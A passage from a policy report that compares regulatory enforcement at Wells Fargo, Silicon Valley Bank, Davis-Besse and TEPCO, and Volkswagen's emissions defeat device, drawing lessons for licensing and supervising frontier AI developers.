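The Federal Reserve did not prove anything in a hearing, because Wells Fargo waived its right to one and its directors signed the order. According to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the company would also replace four directors by the end of the year. The order did not require this, as *Implications of the Federal Reserve’s Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, points out, but the announcement made it difficult for the directors to stay. The Federal Reserve also published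 letters telling Stumpf and a former lead director that they had performed inadequately.

Wells Fargo's executives expected to satisfy the conditions by the end of 2018. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) reports that the regulator rejected the bank's first plan and was still waiting for an acceptable one two and a half years into the cap. Stumpf's successor, Tim Sloan, resigned in March 2019, shortly after the OCC publicly criticised the bank's progress. Charlie Scharf, an outsider, replaced him later that year and hired thousands of people to work on risk and controls. They checked the bank's procedures one by one for gaps. In one branch, a manager investigating a complaint had found a closet full of unopened deposit bags. Executives responsible for repairs had to defend their work before a panel, which scored it out of 100 and sent poor work back.

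On 3 June 2025, more than seven years after its order restricted Wells Fargo's growth, the Federal Reserve announced that the bank had met the conditions for lifting the restriction (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026, after a second outside review (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Politics may have influenced the timing, since the Trump administration wanted lighter regulation. But Michael Barr, whom President Biden had put in charge of supervision at the Federal Reserve, also supported lifting the cap. In a statement in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025), he credited focused managers, a strong board and strict supervision. It is harder to tell whether customers were safer. In December 2022, almost five years into the cap, the consumer bureau ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over other abuses, including wrongful seizures of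 cars and homes, some of which had continued into that year.

### Why a cap hurts more than a fine

Levitt puts the profits Wells Fargo missed because of the cap at about $36 billion. This assumes that the company's assets would otherwise have grown as fast as those of its main competitors and earned its usual margins. A similar Bloomberg estimate in August 2020 was only $4 billion. If the two are comparable, the cap cost about $1.6 billion a year at first and about $7 billion a year after that, as rivals grew and Wells Fargo did not. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, a *Risk.net* analysis, found that other large American banks had increased their assets by between 18.5 and 141.8 per cent by early 2025.

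These estimates could be too high, because Wells Fargo, distracted by scandal, might have grown more slowly than its competitors even without the cap. In 2025, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo*, a Citigroup analyst thought that weak demand for loans was holding the bank back more than the cap was. The estimates could also be too low, because they leave out the billions that Wells Fargo spent on repairs. But even a tenth of $36 billion would be about 19 times the 2016 penalties.

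A cap works partly because of the size of the loss and partly because the loss continues until the firm shows that it has improved. A firm that expects to escape detection can ignore the threat of a fine, but by the time a cap is in place, the regulator has already detected the problem. The cap also gives a bank a reason to finish its repairs quickly, which it wouldn't have after paying a fine. Suppose a cap costs a bank $5 billion a year. If the bank could finish its repairs a year sooner by spending another $1 billion on staff, it would gain $4 billion overall.

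Executives also find it harder to leave shareholders to bear the consequences of a cap, because analysts ask about it every quarter and a chief executive who cannot get it lifted looks like a failure. The American aviation regulator took the same approach in 2024 when it limited Boeing's production of the 737 MAX.

However, the limit on Wells Fargo's growth also hurt innocent customers. When the pandemic began in 2020, the bank calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion of the government's emergency loans to small businesses before it reached the limit. The Federal Reserve soon agreed not to count those loans, but the bank had already fallen behind. Levitt reports that it had arranged only about $120 million of loans when the programme's first $349 billion ran out. A regulator that limits a firm's growth should therefore decide in advance what to exempt in an emergency.

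The cap also gave Wells Fargo a reason to exaggerate its progress. Before lifting the cap, the Federal Reserve relied on outside reviewers and did its own assessment. This took time, but it made it riskier for the bank to claim success falsely.

### Removing and barring bankers

Under American law, bank regulators can remove a director or manager and bar them from the whole banking industry with a prohibition order. The regulator has to establish three things. First, the person must have broken a law or order, taken part in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached their duty to the bank. Second, the conduct must have harmed the bank or be likely to, harmed its depositors' interests, or benefited the person. Third, the person must have acted dishonestly or shown wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety, so incompetence alone is not enough. In an urgent case, the regulator can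 suspend someone before any hearing, and that person then has ten days to ask a court to block the suspension.

A banker who violates a prohibition order by taking a job at another bank commits a crime. A similar order in the AI industry would have barred Altman from taking the job Microsoft offered him in 2023.

The Wells Fargo cases moved slowly. Stumpf accepted a ban and a $17.5 million penalty in January 2020, more than three years after he resigned. Tolstedt accepted a ban and a $17 million penalty in 2023. She also pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, and a court sentenced her to probation, including six months of home confinement. The bank's board acted sooner, and by April 2017 it had taken back or cancelled about $69 million of Stumpf's pay and $67 million of Tolstedt's, much more than the regulators later collected from them.

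Executives who fought the charges did better. The OCC accused Claudia Russ Anderson, the branch network's chief risk officer, of misleading examiners in 2015, partly by telling them that nobody lost their job for missing sales goals. She denied the charges, but after a hearing that lasted months, the acting comptroller ordered her in January 2025 to pay $10 million and barred her from banking. She appealed, and nine months later the OCC dropped both the penalty and the ban. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2025) only requires her to obey banking law and show the order to any bank that wants to employ her. The agency had also ordered two auditors to pay $8.5 million, but later settled with them for a total of $150,000.

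American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports conflicting explanations for the settlement. Russ Anderson's lawyers said that the OCC had finally understood that its case had no merit. The retired judge who had heard the case suspected that the agency expected to lose in the appeals court. An agency spokesperson defended all the cases, which had brought in more than $43 million from former executives. The judge said that low-paid branch workers who had lost their jobs would probably find the auditors' penalties laughable.

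A long delay in banning an executive matters less if the executive has already left, but the bans at Wells Fargo did not remove any leader who was still in charge. Public anger forced Stumpf out, and the OCC's criticism of the bank's progress probably hastened Sloan's departure.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Under the Senior Managers Regime, a British bank needs regulators' approval to appoint someone to a senior post. Parliament passed the regime after the 2008 financial crisis, in which few executives of failed banks faced any personal penalty, and it came into force in 2016. The bank's application includes a statement of responsibilities, which lists what the person will answer for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can punish the manager, provided it can show that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

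The original version would have gone further by making managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but the government dropped this requirement before the regime began. Even so, when something goes wrong and executives have every reason to blame each other, a regulator no longer has to work out who was in charge.

In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised an executive he had recently hired. He kept his job. The following year, the Financial Conduct Authority asked Barclays about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. Staley approved a reply saying that the two had not been close and that their last contact was well before he joined the bank in 2015. Emails later showed that they had been close friends, and the authority found that he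 had been in touch with Epstein shortly before his appointment. He left Barclays in 2021. The authority decided in 2023 to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts in finance. He appealed, and in June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

The authority had to show only that Staley had allowed a misleading answer to reach it. It did not have to show that Barclays had lost money or that he had committed a crime. This seems a good standard for any industry in which officials depend on what a firm's leaders tell them. A final decision still took almost six years, although the authority's inquiries pushed Staley out after two.

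Technology managers can be liable too. When the British bank TSB moved to a new computer system in 2018, many customers could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not adequately checked that a supplier was ready.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve was far less forceful with Silicon Valley Bank than with Wells Fargo, although its regional office in San Francisco oversaw both. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

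Examiners had seen many of the weaknesses. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the number at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, which Barr led and published that April. In late 2021 examiners had criticised how the bank planned for a sudden loss of deposits. In the summer of 2022 they downgraded their rating of its management and began drafting a private agreement that would have required improvements, but they had not finished it when the bank failed. Meanwhile, the bank's managers had changed the assumptions in their model of interest-rate risk, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it.

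Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully understood the danger and had not forced the bank to fix the problems they found. Staff told his reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Under those conditions, an examiner can keep recording findings without ever making a decision that anyone will challenge.

Michelle Bowman, who took over supervision at the Federal Reserve in 2025, thinks examiners spent too much time on procedures and paperwork and not enough on the risks that cause banks to fail. She is partly right, since the 31 findings varied widely in importance and examiners did not tell the bank to correct its modelling of interest-rate risk until late 2022. But a shorter list would not have helped unless somebody was willing to act on it. A deadline after which an open finding automatically restricts growth would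 have removed some of the discretion that examiners failed to use.

### Penalties after Jarkesy, and narrower supervision

Legal doubts about in-house tribunals have weakened regulators' position against executives who refuse to settle. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a $300,000 penalty that the Securities and Exchange Commission had imposed through its own tribunal on a hedge fund manager it accused of fraud. The justices held, by six votes to three, that he was entitled to a jury because the claim closely resembled a common-law action for fraud and the penalty was meant to punish him rather than compensate anyone.

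The court left an exception for "public rights", a poorly defined group of matters, such as immigration and tax collection, that agencies may decide without a jury. Bank regulators argue that their cases belong in it. Lower courts have disagreed about how far *Jarkesy* extends. In 2025 one appeals court threw out a $57 million fine that the telecommunications regulator had imposed on AT&T. Two others upheld similar fines on its competitors, reasoning that those companies could have refused to pay and then had a jury trial. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the dispute.

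After *Jarkesy*, an agency can still sue for penalties in an ordinary federal court. The ruling did not address orders that prevent future harm, such as a growth cap or a ban, for which American courts have not traditionally required a jury. A legislature that creates an AI regulator would be wise to have it seek large fines in court but set and enforce licence conditions itself.

Officials have also chosen to narrow American bank supervision. In 2025 the OCC and the Federal Reserve told examiners to stop assessing "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity will hurt a bank. Critics had complained that examiners used it to push banks to drop lawful but unpopular customers. Bowman told the Federal Reserve's examiners to focus on material financial risks, and planned to cut her division's staff by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. In October 2025 the OCC and the agency that insures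 deposits proposed to define an unsafe or unsound practice as one that has materially harmed, or is likely to materially harm, a bank's finances or the insurance fund.

That definition would have made it harder to act early against Wells Fargo. In 2010 the unauthorised accounts posed no visible threat to the bank's solvency, and an examiner worried about the 700 complaints would have had to show that employees were breaking a specific law. In its review, the OCC also criticised examiners for leaving customer complaints out of their assessment of reputation risk, but it has since abolished that assessment. A similar test would be useless for AI, because the people a dangerous model might hurt are mostly outside the company, which could be in excellent financial health at the time.

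### What carries over to AI developers

Unlike AI developers, banks depend on a government guarantee, which gives them a reason to accept supervision. The American government insures deposits up to $250,000 per customer at each bank. Few households would leave their savings in an uninsured bank, and a bank that defies its supervisors can lose its insurance. The public also has a financial reason to inspect banks, because the insurance fund pays when one fails. People will use a chatbot without a government guarantee, so to get the same cooperation from frontier developers, a legislature would have to make supervision a condition of something the developers need, such as permission to sell their models or to run very large data centres.

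Regulators can also close a bank without ending its services. Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday, and by Monday its customers could use their accounts at a new bank under government control. This makes closure a credible threat even against a large bank. No agency is ready to take over a frontier AI developer in a weekend, and the staff might leave, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. An AI regulator would therefore depend more on intermediate sanctions, such as the growth cap.

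Standing inspection should work well for AI developers too, provided inspectors verify what the company tells them. Keeping findings secret is harder to justify for a developer than for a bank, because publishing a developer's faults would not cause a run. Some details would help hackers or competitors, but the regulator could withhold those and still publish how many serious findings a company has left unresolved, and for how long.

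Holding named executives responsible is more complicated. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, note that financial regulation in Britain explicitly assumes that people can foresee and control the risks of what their firm does. An AI system that chooses its own means to a goal weakens both assumptions. A manager could fairly say that nobody expected a model to break into another company's computers. But people still decide whether to run a test, ignore a warning or release a model, and a regulator could require each developer to name the executive responsible for each of those decisions.

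A cap on an AI company's growth would need a measure as easy to check as a bank's total assets. Revenue and the number of users would be simple measures, and capping either would hurt a company that has promised investors rapid growth. But neither cap would restrain a leader who cares more about using the best model inside the company than about selling it. For that, the regulator would have to limit the computing power available for training and running models, and would need its own way of measuring it.

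## Davis-Besse, Tokyo Electric and the licensing of nuclear operators

A nuclear company must show a regulator that a reactor will be safe and get approval before starting it. A licensed bank can launch most products without prior approval, and its supervisors step in when they find a problem. Some proposals for AI would adopt the nuclear approach, so it matters how well that approach has worked when operators lied.

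### What a nuclear licence requires

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, can consider an applicant's character as well as its engineering and finances. The first licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can extend it by 20 years at a time. The licence contains detailed limits that the company cannot change without permission. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's auditors, gives an example from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. No water could leak through the "pressure boundary", the metal that holds in the reactor's cooling water, and the company had to shut the reactor down within 36 hours if it found such a leak. When a company breaks a condition, the NRC can fine it, or change, suspend or revoke the licence.

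The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant. Federal rules entitle them to the same immediate access as regular employees, and the company must give them an office on the site free of charge. It may not warn its staff that an inspector is coming.

Inspectors can see only a small part of a plant, so the NRC also relies on what the company tells it. That information, and the records the company keeps, must be complete and accurate in every respect that matters to safety. A company can breach this duty through an honest mistake, which makes the duty much easier to enforce than if the regulator had to prove a lie every time.

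A separate rule on deliberate misconduct applies to employees and contractors. NRC (2005) concluded that an engineer at Davis-Besse had deliberately given false information about the reactor, which put the company in breach of the duty of accuracy and made him personally liable to a ban under the misconduct rule. British bank regulators approve senior managers before they start work, but the NRC licenses only the people who operate the reactor's controls and deals with other managers after something has gone wrong.

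### What the inspectors at Davis-Besse saw

Davis-Besse's reactor had a steel lid more than six inches thick, with 69 tubes passing through it. The cooling water contained boric acid, which can eat through ordinary steel. In early 2001 engineers at a similar plant in South Carolina found cracks running around such tubes. A badly cracked tube could shoot out of the lid and let the cooling water escape.

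In August 2001, the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. Inspecting the tubes meant shutting down the reactor. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March, and the NRC eventually agreed to let it wait until 16 February 2002.

In March, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Acid had eaten through the thick steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold the water in. The lining had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the emergency cooling had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid would have lasted another two to 13 months.

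The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, while resident inspectors worked at the plant and knew about several symptoms. The company had seldom needed to clean acid deposits off its air coolers before 1998, but it cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters that normally lasted a month clogged hundreds of times and contained rust. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown one inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The inspector told GAO that he did not remember the photographs but would not have thought them important at the time.

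Neither inspector knew what the rust meant. Specialists elsewhere in the NRC might have known, but the inspectors' reports did not reach them. A procedure introduced in 2000 kept minor issues out of inspection reports. The regional office had vacancies and, because it rated FirstEnergy a good performer, was busy with plants it considered worse. Wells Fargo had benefited from a similar reputation with its examiners.

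The formal leak limits did not help either. FirstEnergy had to act only if the plant lost more than one gallon of water a minute from unidentified sources. It later estimated that the leak that destroyed the lid was 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of that limit. A stricter rule banning leaks through the pressure boundary also applied, but FirstEnergy could find this leak only by looking for it.

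France had dealt with the same risk by requiring operators to remove the insulation and examine the tubes each time they refuelled. These inspections were so expensive for reactors with signs of cracking that operators replaced the lids. Even an inspector with free access to a plant needs to know what to look for, but a compulsory test can reveal a fault that nobody on site suspects.

### The shutdown order that the NRC did not issue

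By mid-September 2001, before anyone knew about the hole, NRC staff had concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of the five safety principles they were using to decide whether the plant could delay its inspection. All six other reactors by the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking tubes. Staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November.

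At the end of the month, the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to avert it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to bring its shutdown forward by six weeks, lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and assign an operator to start the emergency cooling if a tube failed. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing", but the agency accepted them within days. It later discovered that the assigned operator would also have had other duties.

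The NRC also had a calculation of the risk. It put the chance that a cracked tube would cause a serious loss of water at 2 per cent a year, and used FirstEnergy's figure of 0.27 per cent for the chance that such an accident would damage the core. The combined risk was

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year,

or about one in 18,500. Over the 47 days in dispute it comes to roughly one in 140,000. That sounds small, but the annual rate was above the level the NRC normally accepted. GAO's consultants thought the uncertainty was so large that the estimate was of questionable value. It also left out the hole in the lid, which nobody at the NRC knew about.

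The NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, concluded in December 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the agency appeared to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The official in charge of reactor regulation had told investigators that he never meant to issue the order because he thought he lacked a legal basis for it.

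The commissioners were angry about the findings. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), called four of the five "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" and accepted the fifth only in part. He pointed out that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that the plant could safely run until February, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. No senior official remembered the head of reactor regulation raising doubts about the order. Meserve insisted that the agency would have issued the order if the company had not justified a delay, and that it was unfair to judge the staff by corrosion they had not known about.

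He was right about hindsight, but the staff had accepted a justification from a company that was misleading them. The staff also kept such poor records that GAO could not tell whether money had influenced the decision. Meserve conceded that they should have documented their reasons earlier.

The burden of proof had also moved during the negotiations. In August the company had to justify any delay, but by November NRC staff were trying to explain why 31 December was safer than 1 January. Some of them believed they needed direct proof of a leak, which they could get only by shutting the plant and inspecting it. GAO called this a Catch-22. Meserve replied that proof was necessary only for an order alleging a known leak, whereas the draft order was based on the wider risk to the public. The agency could have avoided the argument with a condition ending the reactor's permission to run if the company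 did not complete the inspection on time. An AI regulator could face the same difficulty if it needed evidence from a dangerous-capability test before it could order the developer to run one.

The NRC had ordered an operating plant to close only once in its 28 years, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect a regulator to use its harshest sanction rarely, but FirstEnergy had good reason to think it could still negotiate after the NRC drafted an order to close Davis-Besse.

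### The false letters and their punishment

FirstEnergy's engineers had never been able to see the whole reactor lid. The appeals court opinion attached to a filing by NRC (2010) describes how they pushed a camera through small holes around its edge. In 1996 the engineer Prasoon Goyal estimated that he could inspect only 50 or 60 per cent of the surface. By 2000 the deposits were so thick that the camera could not fit through five of the 18 holes. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of cleaning, placed a formal hold on the lid that required action before the reactor could restart. David Geisen, a manager, removed the hold, stating that workers would first clean off all the deposits, but they did not.

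In 2001, when the NRC asked about past inspections, Siemaszko's first draft claimed that engineers had inspected 95 per cent of the tubes. He changed the figure to a "majority" after Goyal questioned it, then to 90 per cent after a contractor asked what "majority" meant. According to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), prosecutors alleged that the company's letters described inspections of areas that nobody could have inspected, and that two of the accused had supplied photographs with captions that made the conditions look better than they were.

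The NRC's *EA-05-071* (2005) imposed a penalty of $5.45 million on FENOC, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, including $5 million for running the reactor with a leak. The agency could have charged about $75 million for that violation alone, but it wanted to deter rather than punish, and the company had already lost a great deal of money during the shutdown. The NRC wrote that it would have closed the plant immediately if it had known of the leak. FENOC paid but declined to address whether the violations had been wilful.

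FirstEnergy was more forthcoming in January 2006, because it faced criminal charges. It agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. In return, prosecutors deferred the case. They told reporters that the company could not pass this fine or the earlier one on to its electricity customers, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006).

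The $28 million included a financial penalty that, according to the Justice Department, reflected the revenue FirstEnergy had gained from the delay. A penalty of that size is too small to deter a company that has any chance of escaping detection. The NRC's refusal to let Davis-Besse restart for two years was a much stronger deterrent, because it cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, some 19 times the two fines combined.

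The NRC made FirstEnergy replace the lid, correct the programmes that had failed, and show that its managers now took safety seriously. The company also replaced managers at the plant. It then had to commission independent assessments of important activities there every year for five years (NRC, 2006). A regulator can demand far more from a company that needs permission to reopen than from one that only has to pay a fine.

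Individuals received light sentences. A jury convicted Geisen in 2007, and a judge gave him four months of home confinement and three years' probation, according to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). He lost his appeal, and the appeals court approved a jury instruction on deliberate ignorance, the principle that someone who chooses not to learn the truth can be as guilty as someone who knows it. Prosecutors could use this principle against executives who arrange not to hear bad news.

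Another jury convicted Siemaszko in 2008. NRC (2009) reports that he received three years' probation, a $4,500 fine and a restriction on nuclear work until 2012. He had said that managers rejected his requests to finish the cleaning. But the Justice Department (2008) noted that the Labor Department had dismissed his whistleblower complaint and an investigator had testified that Siemaszko admitted lying to the NRC. The contractor who coordinated the letters was acquitted, and prosecutors deferred the charges against Goyal. Prosecutors charged none of the company's senior executives, according to Claims Journal (2008).

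The NRC also issued five-year bans to Geisen, Siemaszko and two other managers, and a one-year ban to Goyal. Geisen contested his ban, and the NRC says the papers in that dispute included an agreement by the company to indemnify him. If an employer covers a manager's legal costs, a ban may be the only part of the punishment that affects the manager personally.

The settlement did not prevent later misconduct by the parent company, FirstEnergy. In 2021 the company admitted to conspiring to bribe the speaker of Ohio's House in return for a law that subsidised Davis-Besse and another nuclear plant.

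### Tokyo Electric's record

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had deceived its regulator for longer than FirstEnergy had. In August 2002, Japanese officials revealed that TEPCO had falsified inspection records at its three nuclear plants since the 1980s, partly to hide cracks. An inspector who had worked at the plants for General Electric had written to the government about the falsification in 2000. The regulator, which then belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, asked TEPCO to investigate itself and gave the company the inspector's name.

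TEPCO's chairman and president resigned over the scandal, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were shut for inspections and repairs. But the ministry remained in charge of both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, and in 2007 TEPCO disclosed about 200 more falsifications from earlier years.

In 2008 engineers at Tokyo Electric (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the company's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Executives commissioned more research and did not build a higher sea wall. TEPCO gave the regulator the estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down.

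Judges acquitted the executives of criminal negligence, and in 2025 an appeals court overturned an award of about ¥13 trillion that shareholders had won against four of them in 2022. Both sets of judges doubted that the executives could have foreseen the disaster from the evidence they had. A regulator can decide whether to trust the same company with another reactor without settling that question.

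### How Japan turned character into conditions

After the disaster Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), whose commissioners the prime minister cannot dismiss just because he dislikes their decisions. TEPCO applied in 2013 to restart two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the largest nuclear plant in the world. Like any applicant, it had to show that its reactors could withstand earthquakes and tsunamis, but the NRA also asked whether TEPCO itself was fit to run a nuclear plant.

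In July 2017 the commissioners questioned TEPCO's chairman and president in public and, dissatisfied with their answers, demanded written ones. TEPCO responded with undertakings on seven points, including finishing the clean-up at Fukushima, paying for it, and not putting profit before safety. The NRA found the company eligible that December, but made it write the undertakings into the plant's safety rules, which the law requires an operator to follow and which inspectors can check. A serious breach could lead to an order to stop operating.

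Some of the undertakings, such as not putting profit before safety, are about as hard to enforce as OpenAI's duty to put its mission first. But the rules, which the NRA approved in 2020, also made the president responsible for nuclear safety. When the company learns of a serious new risk, he must decide how to respond, and the company must record the decision, which an inspector can ask to see. If the rule had applied in 2008, TEPCO's president would have had to decide, on the record, how to respond to the tsunami estimate.

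The new rules did not make the company careful straight away. In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the central control room at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. TEPCO told the NRA's staff within a day or so, but the staff did not tell the commissioners until January, after the commissioners had approved the safety rules. As at Davis-Besse, the agency's decision-makers lacked information that others in the agency had. Inspectors then found that many of the plant's intruder detectors had been out of order, without adequate substitutes.

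In April 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel within the plant or loading it into reactors. Interaksyon's *World’s biggest nuclear plant in Japan to resume path towards restart* describes this as a ban on operating, which was its practical effect, because a reactor cannot run without fuel. Like the limit on Wells Fargo's assets, the ban was easy to check and would last until the company satisfied the regulator.

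The NRA refused to lift the order in May 2023 because four problems remained. It lifted the order on 27 December, after a series of inspections and meetings with company officials, according to The Independent's *TEPCO's operational ban is lifted*. JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry body, reports that the NRA had also revisited its 2017 decision and concluded that TEPCO was still eligible. Rechecking a company's fitness seems right in principle, because its character can change when its managers do, and a firm that is checked only once has to behave well only until it gets the licence.

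TEPCO then needed the consent of local politicians, which is customary in Japan although the licensing law does not require it. The governor of Niigata prefecture agreed in November 2025, as the American Nuclear Society's *Japan set to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa* (2025) reports. TEPCO started one reactor on 21 January 2026, stopped it within hours because of an alarm in the control rod system, and started it again in February.

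Nobody can yet tell whether TEPCO has changed or has only learned to satisfy inspectors. But the NRA kept TEPCO, which had a long record of deception, from restarting its reactors until it met conditions that others could verify. The Japanese government had owned a majority of TEPCO since 2012 and wanted the plant to reopen, so the NRA was also resisting pressure from the state.

### Does licensing cost too much?

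Many people in the nuclear industry think that licensing has made reactors too expensive to build. According to an order that President Trump signed in May 2025, 133 American reactors that received permission between 1954 and 1978 were later completed, but only two that received it after that had entered commercial service. The company NuScale reported spending more than $500 million and two million hours of work applying for approval of a small reactor.

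Delay is expensive even when the regulator eventually approves a plant. If a utility has borrowed $5 billion at 8 per cent to build one, each year of delay adds about $400 million in interest. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the NRC often changed its requirements during construction, and builders had to redo finished work. The changes after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident were especially costly.

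But licensing does not explain all of the increase, or perhaps even most of it. Utilities began cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, when demand for electricity slowed and interest rates rose. In a 2020 study of American reactor construction costs, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that. Some of the supervision may itself have been a response to regulation, so the NRC may be partly responsible for the indirect expenses too.

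The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licences in 2012. They opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. Incomplete designs, faulty components and the bankruptcy of the main contractor caused much of the overrun. NuScale obtained approval for its reactor design, but its first project was cancelled in 2023 because the expected price of its electricity had risen and too few customers had signed up.

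The objection is weaker against supervising existing reactors. American plants produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output in the late 1970s, and have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s, with resident inspectors in place. Companies pay for most of this supervision through fees, which came to $546 million in 2004, according to GAO. Even if the country's 104 reactors had paid all of it, the average would have been about $5 million each, although complying with the rules costs much more than the fees. For comparison, Japan's government estimates the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥23 trillion, roughly $150 billion.

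Regulators could therefore keep inspection rights and the duty of accuracy while making approval faster. Fast approval matters even more for AI, because a developer may replace a model within months. Licensing the company, with conditions on how it tests and releases models, would cause less delay than fully reviewing every model.

### Presidential control of the regulator

Congress designed the NRC so that one president could not easily take it over. It has five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By statute, the president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 13 June 2025, President Trump dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving any of these reasons. Three weeks earlier, Trump had ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide on applications for new reactors within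 18 months. It is unclear whether Hanson's views on that order played any part in his dismissal.

A year later the Supreme Court decided a similar case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, about Trump's removal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission. As Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains, the justices held six to three that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of independent executive agencies. They overruled the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the commission exercises executive power, so the president must control it.

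Although the case was not about the NRC, its commissioners have very probably lost their protection from removal, because the NRC issues licences, orders and fines, which are also executive powers. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) expects the ruling to cover the heads of most independent regulators. Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as an exception, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Federal Reserve, which capped Wells Fargo's growth, therefore remains more independent than the NRC.

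Defenders of presidential control argue that voters cannot hold a regulator to account if nobody they elected can dismiss its leaders. Independence also did not stop the NRC's commissioners from letting Davis-Besse run in 2001. A president who cared about safety could now replace commissioners who were too close to the industry.

A president could also replace commissioners who were too strict with a company he favoured. The pressure Trump and Vance put on Nvidia's directors in November 2026 suggests this is a realistic concern for AI. Under the American rule, a government that wanted Kashiwazaki-Kariwa open could have dismissed the NRA's commissioners in 2021 and appointed people who would lift the order.

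Written licence conditions offer some protection because new commissioners cannot quietly delete them. Changing a reactor's licence takes a formal amendment, and people whose interests it affects can ask for a hearing and then go to court. But commissioners can stop enforcing a condition without removing it, and since *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, American courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. In that case, someone outside the agency would need the power to act. Niigata's governor could in practice have kept TEPCO's reactors closed after the NRA approved them, but American governors have no equivalent power, because federal law reserves nuclear safety to the NRC.

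## Volkswagen and the product that behaved differently under test

A compulsory inspection would have exposed the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, because a lid looks the same whether or not anyone is checking it. Volkswagen's diesel cars, by contrast, passed a compulsory test in the United States for every model year from 2009 to 2015 because their software recognised the test and kept emissions low until it was over.

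A carmaker may not sell a new model in America until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has certified it. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues a separate approval for California. The company must apply again for each model year, submitting the results of a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. It must also describe any design feature that alters how the emissions controls work. The EPA will not certify a car with a "defeat device", which is, roughly, a design feature that weakens those controls in normal driving without a good technical reason.

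In its 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers had begun work on a defeat device in 2006. Their supervisors had realised that the diesel engine they were designing for the American market could not meet a new limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and still attract enough buyers. Some engineers objected that autumn to a supervisor in charge of engine development, who decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. On the road, the finished cars sometimes emitted nitrogen oxides at 35 times the legal limit.

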